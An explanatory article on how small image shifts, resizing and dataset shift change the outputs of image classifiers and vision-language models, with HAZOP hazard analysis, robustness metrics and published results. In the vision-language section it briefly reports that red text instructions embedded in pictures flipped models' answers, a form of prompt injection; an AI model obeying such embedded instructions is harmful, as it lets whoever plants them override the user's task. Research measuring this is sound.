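# Sensitivity of image classifiers to small translations and natural dataset shift

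## Image classifiers, test sets and guideword hazard analysis

An image classifier is a program that assigns a digital picture to one category from a fixed list, such as "golf ball" or "school bus". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on millions of numerical weights that are adjusted during training on example pictures. In the late 2010s researchers found that a network's output can change when a picture moves by a single pixel, and that networks make more mistakes on newly collected photographs that people still recognise easily. The new photographs are an example of natural dataset shift, a difference between training and test pictures that comes from how people took or selected real photographs rather than from artificial editing.

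Both findings matter outside computer vision because some vehicles now steer and brake partly on the output of such networks. Safety engineers have long used methods for finding hazards in a design before anyone builds it. Many of these methods begin by imagining a departure from intended conditions, and they may not be able to find a failure triggered by a one-pixel movement.

### What a classifier outputs and how researchers score it

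The network computes one score per category for a picture *I* and rescales the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The category with the highest probability is the top-1 prediction, written *f*(*I*). Top-1 accuracy is the share of test pictures for which *f*(*I*) matches the label people gave the picture. A network that gets 38,000 of 50,000 pictures right has a top-1 accuracy of 76%.

This way of scoring considers only which category has the highest probability. A picture given 0.41 for "golf ball" and 0.40 for "ping-pong ball" counts the same as one given 0.99 for "golf ball", although a tiny shift in probability could change only the first prediction. Azulay and Weiss (2018), in *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, therefore measured both how often the top-1 prediction changed after a disturbance and how far, on average, the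 probability of the original top category moved. A large average movement rules out the possibility that all the changed predictions were near-ties.

The pictures usually come from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million photographs sorted under 21,841 concepts. A subset became the standard test of image classification through a yearly competition, which Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues describe in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014). From 2012 the competition used 1,000 categories, 120 of them breeds of dog, with 1,281,167 training pictures, 50,000 validation pictures and 100,000 test pictures. Each picture has one label. The organisers found candidates by sending category names to image search engines in several languages. They paid online workers to confirm that each picture showed the object, and kept a picture only when a convincing majority agreed. A manual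 check of 1,500 test pictures found five wrong labels. The voting also affects how easy the pictures are, because it excluded photographs that puzzled the workers.

Entrants could submit a list of categories for each picture, and the organisers scored the best match, which is more lenient than top-1 accuracy. The organisers did not release the test labels, so most later papers report accuracy on the 50,000 validation pictures and treat those as the test set.

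### Why a held-out test set should predict later performance

The reason to trust such a score is statistical. Suppose all pictures and their labels, past and future, come from one probability distribution. According to a machine-learning lecture at ISTA, an Austrian research institute, the average error on a test set is an unbiased estimate of the expected error on new draws if the test examples are drawn independently from that same distribution and the model was chosen independently of them. The estimate then approaches the true value as the test set grows. At 76% accuracy on 50,000 pictures, the standard error is √(0.76 × 0.24 / 50,000), or about 0.2 percentage points, so chance would rarely move the score by more than 0.4 points.

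Machine learning research relies on this argument. Hardt (2025) describes the standard practice in *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*. Researchers split their data into a training part and a test part, use the training part however they like, and rank the finished models on the test part. According to *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), such tests have become the dominant way to evaluate models, and a new method gains acceptance largely by beating the previous best score.

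These conditions are hard to meet. Future pictures may come from a different source than the test pictures. Even within ImageNet, the training and test pictures match only approximately. The organisers took the training pictures from the existing collection, gathered new ones by the same procedure for validation and testing, and randomly split only the new ones. Today's models are also not independent of the validation pictures, because researchers spent years keeping whatever scored well on them. Hardt reports that critics say this competition leads people to build models that exploit quirks of the data. Video also breaks the independence condition, because each frame is nearly a copy of the one before it. *Model Evaluation, Model Selection, and Algorithm Selection in Machine Learning* (2018) gives data ordered in time as the standard example of dependent data.

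### Shifts, invariance and consistency

A translation, or shift, moves the picture content sideways or up and down by a number of pixels. *T*(*I*, Δ) denotes the picture *I* moved by the offset Δ. There are two common ways to handle the edges, illustrated here by moving a row of four pixels, *a b c d*, one place to the right. In a cyclic shift, the pixel that falls off one edge reappears at the opposite edge, which gives *d a b c*. In a camera-like shift, *d* leaves the view and a new piece of the scene, *z*, enters, which gives *z a b c*.

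A camera-like shift is the kind produced by turning a camera slightly. No camera produces a cyclic shift, but mathematicians like cyclic shifts because they lose no information. In *Lost in Translation*, Shifman and Weiss (2024) make camera-like shifts from ordinary ImageNet pictures by scaling each picture to 256 by 256 pixels, cutting out a 224 by 224 window, and then moving the window by one pixel. Moving it sideways replaces one column of pixels at the edge and shifts the other 223 over by one place.

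A classifier is invariant to a set of shifts if its output stays the same under all of them: *f*(*T*(*I*, Δ)) = *f*(*I*). A system is equivariant if its output shifts by the same amount as the input: *g*(*T*(*I*, Δ)) = *T*(*g*(*I*), Δ). The label "dog" should be invariant, while a box drawn around the dog should be equivariant because it has to move with the dog.

Azulay and Weiss also distinguish full invariance from partial invariance. A fully invariant system gives the same output for any pattern and its shifted copy, while a partially invariant one does so only for patterns that resemble its training images. A network trained on thousands of centred dogs at slightly different positions may therefore classify centred dogs consistently but change its output when a dog in the corner shifts slightly.

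Real networks are invariant on some pictures and not on others, so researchers need a number. Consistency is the share of pictures whose predicted label stays the same after a randomly chosen small shift:

$$\text{consistency} = \mathbb{E}_{I,\Delta}\left[\,\mathbf{1}\{f(T(I,\Delta)) = f(I)\}\,\right]$$

Here **1**{…} equals 1 when the statement in braces is true and 0 otherwise, and 𝔼 takes the average over pictures and shifts. Worst-case accuracy is stricter. It is the share of pictures that the classifier gets right under every shift in an allowed set *S*, which includes the shift of zero pixels:

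$$\text{worst-case accuracy} = \mathbb{E}_{I,y}\left[\,\min_{\Delta \in S}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(T(I,\Delta)) = y\}\,\right]$$

The formula for consistency does not include the correct label *y*, so a classifier that labels every picture "teapot" is perfectly consistent, although it is only 0.1% accurate on the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 pictures per category. Shifman and Weiss also report a worst-case figure, which they call adversarial robustness, but they compare the prediction for each shifted picture with the original prediction instead of the correct label. If the network gives a picture the same wrong label at every position, that picture counts as a success on their measure but as a failure in worst-case accuracy.

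### Accuracy can stand still while answers flip

In this invented example, a classifier labels 100 pictures, then labels them again after someone shifts every picture by one pixel.

| Before the shift | After the shift | Pictures |
|---|---|---|
| correct | correct | 72 |
| correct | wrong | 4 |
| wrong | correct | 4 |
| wrong | a different wrong label | 2 |
| wrong | the same wrong label | 18 |

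Accuracy is 76% both before and after the shift, but ten of the 100 pictures change label, so consistency is 90%. Only 72 pictures are right in both positions, so worst-case accuracy is 72%. If one-pixel shifts are allowed in four directions, and each causes errors on a different four of the original 76 pictures while correcting four others, accuracy is still 76% at every position but worst-case accuracy drops to 60%. The example is realistic. Shifman and Weiss measured 76.74% accuracy and 94.50% consistency under one-pixel shifts for ResNet50, a standard network of the 2010s.

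Evidence that a shift changes predictions is not by itself evidence that it lowers accuracy. Accuracy cannot fall by more than the share of images whose predicted label changes, because only those images can go from correct to wrong. But many labels can change with little effect on accuracy, because newly correct images can offset newly wrong ones. That is tolerable for sorting holiday photographs, but a pedestrian in a newly misclassified image is not helped when another image is corrected.

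### Hazard and operability studies

Averages are also of limited use to engineers who design dangerous industrial plants, since one bad combination of events can cause a disaster. One of their main tools is the hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, in which a team of experts uses a short list of prompts to imagine what could go wrong. Engineers at Britain's Imperial Chemical Industries developed it in the 1960s. Molloy and McDermid (2022) recount in *Safety Assessment for Autonomous Systems' Perception Capabilities* that its original subject was fluid flowing through pipes.

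The International Electrotechnical Commission's *Hazard and operability studies (HAZOP studies)* (2016) defines most of the vocabulary. A part is the section of the system that the team is currently studying. The team describes each part's properties through parameters such as temperature or pressure. The design intent is the range of behaviour that the designer wants or has specified for those properties. A deviation is a departure from the design intent, and a guideword is a prompt that expresses one type of deviation. The basic list has seven guidewords. The plant examples below mostly follow the New South Wales Department of Planning's *HAZOP Guidelines* (2011).

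| Guideword | Meaning | In a chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| No | complete negation of the intent | no forward flow |
| More | quantitative increase | higher pressure |
| Less | quantitative decrease | lower temperature |
| As well as | something in addition | impurities in the product |
| Part of | only some of the intent achieved | one ingredient missing from a mixture |
| Reverse | logical opposite | backward flow |
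| Other than | complete substitution | corrosion instead of normal operation |

The IEC lists four more guidewords for timing and order: early, late, before and after. The team combines guidewords with parameters to make a grid of candidate deviations. Some cells stay empty because combinations like "reverse temperature" are meaningless. For each credible deviation, the team asks what could cause it, what would follow, which safeguards already exist and whether they are enough. Typically, five to eight people, with an experienced chair from outside the operating company, go through the plant drawings line by line.

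The New South Wales guidelines include a worked example about an invented refinery that recovers kerosene from used cleaning solvent. A gas furnace heats oil, and a pump sends the hot oil round a closed loop to a heat exchanger, where it boils the kerosene. The team studies the loop, using the parameter "flow" and the guideword "low", and identifies a failed pump as the cause. With the oil barely moving, the heat exchanger goes cold. The temperature controller, working as designed, makes the problem worse by increasing the gas supply. The furnace burns harder while almost nothing carries its heat away, so it overheats. The team finds no existing safeguard and recommends a flow sensor that sounds an alarm and shuts off the gas.

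Low flow in the same refinery's solvent feed pipe, by contrast, raises the temperature somewhat, but the controls compensate, and the team records "Not a problem" in the minutes. A deviation is only a possible hazard, so the team still has to work out whether it can cause harm.

The two documents define "hazard" differently. The New South Wales Department of Planning defines it as a deviation that could cause damage, injury or another form of loss. The IEC defines it as a source of potential harm, which need not involve a deviation. The difference hardly matters in a refinery, where problems nearly always show up as a flow, level, pressure or temperature outside its range.

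### Physical deviations and the failures without one

For a camera, the closest equivalent to low flow in a pipe is a physical deviation, in which a measurable property of the scene, light, optics or sensor departs from its intended range. Fog cuts the distance at which objects are visible, low sun causes glare, mud covers part of the lens, and a parked van hides half of a pedestrian. Molloy and McDermid note that ordinary colour cameras perform poorly in low light and in scenes with both very bright and very dark areas. An engineer can quantify each of these conditions, set an acceptable range and often fit a sensor to monitor it, much as the refinery team did with its flow alarm.

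HAZOP is not limited to physical quantities. Under the IEC's definitions, the material that passes through a system can be data or software, and safety engineers have since adapted the guidewords to computer vision. Looking only for physical deviations is therefore the analyst's choice, and a reasonable one, because these are the deviations that someone can specify in advance and measure on the road.

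A small camera movement can shift an image by one pixel. If the camera has a 60-degree horizontal field of view and the network receives images 224 columns wide, one column covers about a quarter of a degree. A moving car routinely turns and pitches by that much, so no sensible design intent would exclude such a shift. The predicted label may change even though the light is the same, the lens is clean and the object is in full view. The guidewords "more" and "less" do not identify this hazard, because every parameter is within its range. Newly collected photographs pose a similar difficulty when the network does worse on them even though they show familiar objects in ordinary light, taken with ordinary cameras.

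Under the New South Wales definition, a failure in which nothing physically notable has changed counts as a hazard only if someone can name the deviation behind it. A team that lists only physical deviations has no row in its minutes for such a failure. Whether hazards defined by physical deviations can cover these failures depends partly on how common the failures are and partly on whether a closer look reveals a measurable change.

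## Experiments that shift or resize an image by a few pixels

The most direct way to measure how often a small shift changes a network's label for an image is to classify the image, move it by one pixel, and classify it again. The object, lighting, camera and correct label stay the same, so if the network's label changes, the shift caused it. Newly taken photographs never allow that conclusion, because they differ from the old ones in many ways at once. In a shift experiment, however, the experimenter chooses the images and the shift, and the share of labels that change applies only to those choices. A car maker could not use it to predict how many harmful label changes to expect per hour of driving.

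### Four one-pixel changes

Azulay and Weiss first published their measurements in 2018 and revised the paper in 2019. They downloaded six trained convolutional networks, three from each of the software libraries Keras and PyTorch. Convolutional networks apply the same small filters at every position in a picture, so many researchers had assumed that they give the same answer wherever the object sits. Each network labelled 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet validation pictures before and after a one-pixel change.

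Azulay and Weiss shifted or resized images by one pixel in four ways. In the crop protocol, they cut a random square out of the photograph, scaled it to the network's input size (typically 224 by 224 pixels), and moved the square one pixel diagonally, which resembles a camera shift. For black embedding, they shrank the whole photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it at random on a black canvas, and moved it by one pixel, so that nothing left the frame. Inpainted embedding was the same, except that they filled the canvas with a weighted average of nearby picture colours. In the rescaling protocol, they kept the small photograph in place and enlarged it by one pixel, for instance from 100 to 101. They judged the difference invisible to a person in all four cases.

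The size of the effect depended heavily on the protocol. Across the five networks with tabulated results, the top label changed for 5 to 14% of pictures under cropping and 11 to 29% on the black canvas. The probability of the original top category changed by an average of about 3 to 6 percentage points under cropping and 3 to 9 on the black canvas. Those averages include pictures whose probabilities barely changed, so near-ties are unlikely to account for every label change.

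The Keras copy of ResNet50 produced both extremes, 14% and 29%. The PyTorch copy, which has the same architecture, flipped on 6.1% and 20% of pictures. With 1,000 pictures, chance moves a rate of 6% by about 1.5 points either way, far too little to explain the gap. A flip rate therefore depends on the particular trained network and on the resizing and colour scaling its library applies, and it can differ by a factor of two between networks with the same name.

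The higher figures come from tests on small photographs embedded in a black field, which the networks were not trained on. Azulay and Weiss acknowledge this limitation. A fully invariant network would pass the test even on unfamiliar images, so the results rule out full invariance, but partial invariance, limited to images like those in training, could still exist. To check, they varied the size of the embedded photograph. At around 220 pixels, nearly filling the canvas, a one-pixel change flipped about 10% of labels. At around 100 pixels, it flipped about 30% in the two more modern Keras networks.

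In that experiment, shrinking the photograph also widens the border. The crop protocol helps separate the two effects because it has no border. There, too, flips were rare for photographs that closely resembled training pictures, but the flip rate approached 30% for those that resembled them least. A rate of 30% is therefore about right for an unusual photograph but much too high for a well-framed, typical one. Cropping and embedding give different rates mostly because they sample different mixtures of typical and unusual photographs.

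### Searching for the worst shift and rotation

Azulay and Weiss fixed the change beforehand and never searched for one that would do damage. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, had done exactly that. They turned each picture by an angle θ around its centre and then moved it by δ*u* and δ*v* pixels, so that a pixel at (*u*, *v*) ends up at (*u*′, *v*′), where

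$$u' = u\cos\theta - v\sin\theta + \delta u, \qquad v' = u\sin\theta + v\cos\theta + \delta v$$

Rotating and shifting an image involves only three numbers, the angle and the horizontal and vertical shifts, so a computer can try a grid of combinations. Engstrom and colleagues allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to 24 pixels on 299-pixel ImageNet images. They tested every combination of 31 angles, five horizontal shifts and five vertical shifts, or 775 versions of each image, and computed worst-case accuracy over the grid.

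The ResNet-50 scored 76.0% on the original pictures, 63.4% when rotation and movement were chosen at random, and 31.4% in the worst case. Rotation caused most of the drop, and a 30-degree tilt is plainly visible. With movement alone, accuracy was 73.2% at random positions and 60.4% in the worst case. A typical movement therefore lowered accuracy by less than three points, but about a fifth of the pictures that the network originally got right had at least one position on the grid where it failed.

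Five positions spread evenly over 48 pixels are 12 pixels apart, so this search doesn't measure the effect of one-pixel movements. A complete search would find at least as many failures. *Invariance-inducing regularization using worst-case transformations suffices to boost accuracy and spatial robustness* (2019) describes the same 775-version search and, for some experiments, a finer one with 7,500 versions. Accuracy was only slightly lower with the finer search.

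The failures were easy to find by chance. Ten random tries per picture lowered ImageNet accuracy to 47.8%, nearly two-thirds of the drop caused by the full search. Following the gradient, the standard way to find pixel changes that mislead a classifier, was much less effective and left accuracy at 63.1%. Engstrom and colleagues traced this to an error surface full of small bumps. A classifier can get a picture wrong at one angle, right at a larger one and wrong again at a still larger one, so correct answers at two nearby settings don't guarantee correct answers between them.

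Engstrom and colleagues tested whether the networks failed because part of the object had left the frame. They placed the images on a larger black canvas, so that no shift could cut anything off, and trained networks on these images. The ImageNet result got worse, with shifts alone reducing accuracy from 73.6% to 28.0%. Missing content therefore cannot be the main explanation, although it is not obvious why the canvas made the result so much worse.

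Training on transformed images helped less with translation than the overall results suggest. When Engstrom and colleagues trained on randomly rotated and translated images, worst-case accuracy on ImageNet rose by only 1.5 points, and accuracy on the original images fell by ten points. Training on the worst of ten random versions of each image raised worst-case accuracy to 52.8% without lowering accuracy on the originals. Almost all of that gain was in accuracy on rotated images, and worst-case accuracy under translation alone rose only from 60.4% to 61.2%.

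### One-pixel camera movements in newer networks

All these networks date from the 2010s. In 2024, Shifman and Weiss repeated the one-pixel test on models that were then close to the best available. OpenCLIP was trained on two billion captioned images, DINOv2 on a very large unlabelled collection, and ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network, on ImageNet in the usual way. They used camera-like shifts and selected 1,000 ImageNet images in which the object stays inside the frame at every tested position, so a change in prediction could not be caused by the object leaving the frame.

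Shifman and Weiss checked whether a shift changed the predicted label and whether it changed the network's representation of the picture. A representation is the list of numbers that a network computes just before it chooses a label, and other programs often use it as input. To decide whether a representation had changed noticeably, they used it to find the most similar picture among 1,300 others of the same category. They counted a change if the shifted picture's closest match differed from the original's. The table gives the percentage of pictures that changed after a one-pixel shift.

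| Model | Label, random shift | Label, worst shift | Nearest neighbour, random shift | Nearest neighbour, worst shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 5.5 | 13.6 | 24.0 | 53.7 |
| ConvNeXt-T (small) | 3.9 | 10.2 | 16.9 | 40.8 |
| ConvNeXt-L (large) | 2.1 | 5.7 | 13.7 | 34.4 |
| OpenCLIP | 5.6 | 14.6 | 18.0 | 43.0 |
| DINOv2 | 2.4 | 6.6 | 15.2 | 37.6 |

The paper's abstract reports an effect on about 40% of test images for models such as OpenCLIP and DINOv2. That figure comes from the last column and is not the share of images whose label changes. For DINOv2, labels change for only about one-sixth as many images even in the worst case, and for less than one-fifteenth as many under a random shift.

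The retrieval test is very strict. Among 1,300 pictures of golf balls, several may be almost equally similar to the original image, so a tiny change in the representation is enough to swap one for another. Shifman and Weiss defend the test by arguing that many systems now build on these representations without using ImageNet labels, so a stable label on one task does not guarantee a stable result on the next. That is a fair reason to measure retrieval stability, but nobody would notice a different golf ball as a mistake, and the test does not distinguish a large change in the representation from a tiny one that reorders nearly tied images.

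The label figures are less dramatic. The 5.5% for ResNet50 is close to the 6.1% that Azulay and Weiss found for the PyTorch copy under cropping, and DINOv2 and ConvNeXt-L had less than half ResNet50's rate. The amount of training data does not seem to explain this improvement, since ConvNeXt-L did as well as DINOv2 and OpenCLIP did no better than ResNet50. The OpenCLIP comparison is a little unfair, however, because its labels came from a vote among similar images, while the labels for the other models in the table came from a trained classifier.

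The gap between random and worst-case shifts widens as the shifts get larger. At nine pixels, DINOv2's label changed for 4.1% of pictures under a random shift and 15.8% under the worst one, while OpenCLIP's changed for 9.5% and 34.8%. The worst-case rate grows fast because a larger range contains more positions, and only one of them has to change the label. Most positions remain harmless, so the random rate grows slowly. The random rate roughly describes what happens in a program that sorts single photographs. The worst-case rate is the better guide for a system that watches the same object for several seconds and reacts to any single wrong label, because the object appears in many positions.

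### Vision-language models

Much of the newer testing concerns vision-language models, which take an image and a written question and reply in text. In *Questioning the Stability of Visual Question Answering*, Rosenfeld, Glazer and Fetaya (2025) gave the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B a picture and asked whether it contained two monarch butterflies. The model's answer changed from yes to no after a cyclic shift of two pixels to the left, and went back and forth at other small offsets. The probability of "yes" changed by large amounts, so the flips were not just small fluctuations around 50%.

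For their main experiment they altered each picture in 27 ways:

- eight cyclic shifts to the left or right, by 4 to 16 pixels
- eight changes of border, adding or removing 4 to 16 pixels on every side
- one reduction to 90% of the original size, and two more with a black or white border to restore the original dimensions
- two rotations, by 30 degrees in either direction
- six short texts in red near the centre, such as an instruction to answer "No"

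Among these 27 changes, a rotation can alter the correct answer to a question about direction, and a written instruction is closer to an attack than to a disturbance. None of the 27 is a one-pixel shift, but a larger shift can become nearly that small when a model shrinks the picture. LLaVA-1.5 reduces its input to 336 by 336 pixels, so a four-pixel shift of a picture 1,024 pixels wide becomes a shift of little more than one pixel. This may partly explain why LLaVA looks comparatively steady.

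Rosenfeld and colleagues report two rates. The first is the share of altered pictures for which the model's answer differs from its original answer. The second is the share of picture-and-question pairs for which at least one alteration changes the answer, so it rises with the number of alterations tried. The figures below, in percent, come from NaturalBench, a test that pairs each question with two photographs that require different answers. Rosenfeld and colleagues ran the two closed models, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, on only the first 560 images.

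| Model | Answers changed per shift | Pairs changed by at least one of 8 shifts | Pairs changed by at least one of 27 alterations |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 4 | 11 | 23 |
| InternVL | 5 | 14 | 32 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 5 | 14 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 6 | 17 | 36 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 8 | 24 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 7 | 17 | 49 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 19 | 93 |

The 93% for GPT-4o comes almost entirely from the red texts, which alone changed at least one answer for 92% of pairs. This is a serious finding about hidden instructions in pictures, but it has little to do with small shifts. On shifts, the closed models did about as well as Qwen2.5-VL and slightly worse than the other open models.

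The flips are also concentrated in a minority of pairs that flip repeatedly. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, 17% of pairs flip at least once across the eight shifts. If every pair had an independent 6% chance of flipping under each shift, the figure would be 39% (1 − 0.94⁸). Rosenfeld and colleagues found that these fragile pairs are mostly the ones on which the model is unsure. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 79% of all questions correctly, but 88% of those on which no visual alteration changed its answer. On SeedBench, another collection of questions, shifts affected 31% of counting questions at least once but only 14% of questions about the scene as a whole.

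Some of the flips could be noise. Language models usually choose each word by a weighted random draw, so the same question about the same picture can get two different answers. Rosenfeld and colleagues switched off the random draw, which largely rules out noise for the open models. Noise is harder to rule out for GPT-4o and Gemini, because a company's servers can return different answers to identical requests even at this setting. GPT-4o's rate was 8% for shifts, borders, rotations and rescaling alike. Server noise would produce a uniform rate like this, but the uniformity is weak evidence of noise because the open model Qwen2.5-VL-7B has nearly uniform rates too, from 6 to 8%. Submitting the unaltered picture several times and counting the changed answers would measure the noise, but Rosenfeld and colleagues report no such baseline, so it is unclear how much of GPT-4o's 8% comes from altering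 the picture.

*Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) reports similar numbers for a newer model, the small Qwen3-VL-2B, tested on SeedBench with the same kinds of alterations. Shifting the image and altering its border each changed the answer at least once for about 16 to 17% of images, and all alterations together did so for 37.6%. Rosenfeld and colleagues had measured 21% and 34% on the same benchmark for the older but larger Qwen2.5-VL-7B. The two teams may have used different settings, so these figures don't establish a trend.

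### Borders, enlargement and resampling

Resizing is at least as troublesome as shifting. In *Can't Find Waldo*, Schild and de Melo (2026) tested ten open vision-language models on 1,000 questions from five collections. They enlarged each picture by factors of 1.5 to 6 in two ways. Padding places the unchanged picture on a larger white canvas. Interpolation stretches the picture, computing the new pixels from their neighbours, so every object still fills the same fraction of the frame. Neither method adds or removes information needed to answer the question.

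Each model was scored on the questions it had answered correctly at the original size. The score was the share it still answered correctly, averaged over the range of enlargements. Under interpolation, Qwen2.5-VL-7B kept 87% of its correct answers, while the newer Qwen3-VL-8B kept only 68%, although it had been more accurate on the original pictures. Mistral's Pixtral kept 89% under interpolation, but only about half when the white canvas extended the picture in one direction, making it very wide or very tall.

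Padding is open to the same objection as the black canvas of Azulay and Weiss. Schild and de Melo addressed it with a separate set of high-resolution pictures, in which they painted everything irrelevant to the question white. They found that every model did better on the painted versions than on the originals, and concluded that white areas are not harmful in themselves. However, painting over the irrelevant parts also removes distractions, and that benefit could hide some harm from the white areas.

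Enlargement also corrected many answers. Llama-3.2-11B got about half the questions wrong at the original size. Only 11.4% of all questions stayed wrong under every condition, while another 38.7% were wrong at the original size but answered correctly at least once. Schild and de Melo read this as a sign that many errors come from how the model perceives the image rather than from an inability to reason about it. Some of the corrections must be luck, however, because a model that changes its answer often enough will sometimes give the right one when a question allows only a few answers.

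*VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026) tested 11 open models under 133 settings, including small geometric changes as well as the fog, noise and darkness that engineers usually worry about. On the more visual of its two question sets, a strong reduction in brightness lowered the nine main models' accuracy by 1.6 points on average, while the mildest setting of "glass blur", which jumbles neighbouring pixels, lowered it by 8.1 points. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from resampling the image and from bending it like a rubber sheet, at settings that go far beyond a change of a few pixels. Depending on the model, between 64 and 90% of the 42 mild settings lowered accuracy by at most one point.

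Some of the losses in that survey are justified. Mirroring a picture left to right lowered scores by 6.9 points, but it also reverses the correct answer to some questions and makes writing hard to read. The comparison between glass blur and brightness does not have this problem, and it is more useful to anyone who judges a disturbance by how bad it looks. Saxena and colleagues suspect that the cause is how most of these models cut a picture into small square patches before processing it, but they did not test this.

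In a test of larger shifts, Fan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling the Lack of LVLM Robustness to Fundamental Visual Variations*, moved an object across the whole picture and found that 21 models were more accurate near the edges than in the centre. Schild and de Melo found nearly the opposite, with better results for a picture in the middle of the canvas than in its top left corner. They may both be right, because Fan and colleagues moved a single object within a scene, while Schild and de Melo moved a whole photograph. Fan and colleagues' scores also show that a measure of steadiness can mislead when it ignores the correct answer. Phi-3-Vision scored 96.8 out of 100 for robustness to position but named the object correctly in 1.5% of cases, barely above chance with 90 categories.

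The newest models in these studies, such as Qwen3-VL, InternVL3.5 and Molmo2, all have open weights and at most 30 billion parameters. The newest closed models tested are GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, which their makers have long since replaced. None of the studies includes a leading closed model of late 2026, and the results across Qwen generations are too mixed to be a firm basis for predicting how one would do.

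### Comparing the two answers for each picture

Many of these studies still report mainly average accuracy, in which flips in opposite directions cancel. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Paired Evaluations Reveal Under Visual Perturbations*, instead sort pictures into the same five groups as the invented example of 100 pictures in the previous section. With *h* for the share of harmful flips (right to wrong), *r* for corrections (wrong to right) and *w* for changes from one wrong label to another, two simple relations follow:

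$$\text{loss of accuracy} = h - r \qquad\qquad \text{share of labels changed} = h + r + w$$

Across Schild and de Melo's resizing conditions, 8.6% of Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answers changed from right to wrong and 6.7% changed from wrong to right. Average accuracy therefore fell by only about two points, even though about 15% of answers changed between right and wrong. For Llama-3.2-11B, 17.3% of answers changed from right to wrong and 8.3% from wrong to right.

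Even the five groups omit information that matters when a system acts only on confident predictions. Wei and colleagues construct a case with two pictures of the same category and a confidence threshold of 0.8. Before the disturbance, the classifier labels both correctly, the first with confidence 0.9 and the second with 0.6. Afterwards, it labels one correctly with confidence 0.6 and the other incorrectly with confidence 0.8. If the first picture is now mislabeled, the system acts on a wrong answer where it previously acted on a right one. If the second is now mislabeled, the system's confidence in the first has fallen below the threshold, and it acts on an error in the second, where it previously took no action. Accuracy and all five counts are the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires a record of which answer belongs to which picture.

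Wei and colleagues also tested whether digital corruptions predict failures on photographs taken with a real camera. They used 1,000 ImageNet pictures that other researchers had displayed on a screen or printed on paper and then photographed again under many settings. For each of 44 classifiers, they took the pictures it labelled correctly in their original form and ranked them by how much probability the correct category kept, on average, under 18 digital corruptions. The most fragile fifth contained 67% of the failures on mild screen photographs and 45% of those on mild prints, compared with about 20% for a random fifth. When they instead ranked the pictures by the classifier's confidence in the original, which requires no corruptions, the lowest fifth contained 58% and 36%.

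Reactions to artificial corruptions therefore carry over to real cameras, at least for identifying fragile pictures, and they add about nine points over confidence alone. However, none of the 18 corruptions was a one-pixel shift, and ranking the pictures by which are likely to fail first does not measure how often a camera in use will encounter the conditions that make them fail.

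## Why small shifts change the output, and networks built to prevent it

Azulay and Weiss identify two causes of convolutional networks' sensitivity to one-pixel shifts. The networks discard values between layers in a way that breaks invariance to shifts, and training restores that invariance only for images that resemble the training set. Several research groups have since built networks without the first fault, and their results show how much of the sensitivity that fault causes.

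### Convolution, averaging and subsampling

A convolutional layer applies a small filter at every position *x* and records the response *r*(*x*). If the picture moves three pixels to the right, so does the whole map of responses. Many networks, including ResNet50, finish with global average pooling, which replaces each map with its average over all positions. Shifting the map does not change this average. Apart from effects at the edges of the picture, a network that only convolves and then averages is therefore invariant to translation, even for patterns absent from its training data.

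Real networks also subsample. A layer with a stride of two keeps only every second value in each direction, which saves computation and lets later filters cover more of the picture. The values it keeps depend on how the object lines up with the grid. Zhang (2019), in *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, gives a small example with the row 0 0 1 1 0 0 1 1. Max-pooling, a common operation, takes the larger of two neighbours at each position and keeps every second result, giving 0 1 0 1. If the row is first shifted cyclically by one place, the result is 1 1 1 1, which has twice the average.

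When a layer has a stride of two, shifting its input by two places moves its output without changing the values. Each further layer with a stride of two doubles the shift needed to guarantee that the network's final output stays the same. In InceptionResNetV2, which Azulay and Weiss tested, the combined factor is 60. Exact invariance therefore holds only for shifts that are multiples of 60 pixels both horizontally and vertically, or one shift in 3,600.

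If this account is right, a network's sensitivity to shifts should repeat at the spacing of the grid, and it does. Zhang examined a VGG network trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten categories. The output of every layer before the first subsampling step moved exactly with the input. After that step, this was true only for shifts by an even number of pixels, and each later subsampling step doubled the required multiple. Lee, Yang and Wang (2020), in *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, pasted 200 cut-out objects at every possible position on a white background and found that the similarities between the networks' features formed a visible grid. In *Parameter-Efficient Architectural Modifications for Translation-Invariant CNNs* (2026), adding global average pooling to VGG-type networks greatly reduced their sensitivity to shifts, but accuracy still peaked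 whenever the shift matched the stride.

### When subsampling does no harm

Subsampling is harmless if the surviving values contain enough information to reconstruct the discarded ones. Azulay and Weiss build on a property called shiftability, which researchers in signal processing had defined in 1992. A response *r*(*x*) is shiftable if its value at any position can be interpolated from its values at the sampled positions *x*ᵢ with a fixed weighting function *B*:

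$$r(x) = \sum_i B(x - x_i)\, r(x_i)$$

Averaging the samples of a shiftable response gives an invariant result. To prove it, add up both sides over all positions *x*:

$$\sum_x r(x) = \sum_i r(x_i) \sum_x B(x - x_i) = K \sum_i r(x_i)$$

The inner sum has the same value *K* for every sample, because moving *B* along does not change its total. The left side is the sum over the full response map, and this sum does not change when the picture shifts. The sum over the samples is the left side divided by *K*, so it does not change either, even though the individual samples may all be different after the shift.

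A response is shiftable if it meets the Nyquist condition, a classic result about sampling, which requires the sampling frequency to be at least twice the highest frequency in the response. With a stride of two, the samples are two pixels apart, so the response must not contain ripples with a period shorter than four pixels. Finer ripples cause aliasing, which means their samples look like those of a slower ripple.

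If a filter responds to a dog's eye only when the eye is exactly at its centre, the response map has a single sharp spike. A stride of two keeps or deletes that spike, depending on whether the eye sits on an even or an odd pixel. A filter that responds more broadly produces a smooth bump, and if the bump is smooth enough, its samples add up to the same total wherever it lies.

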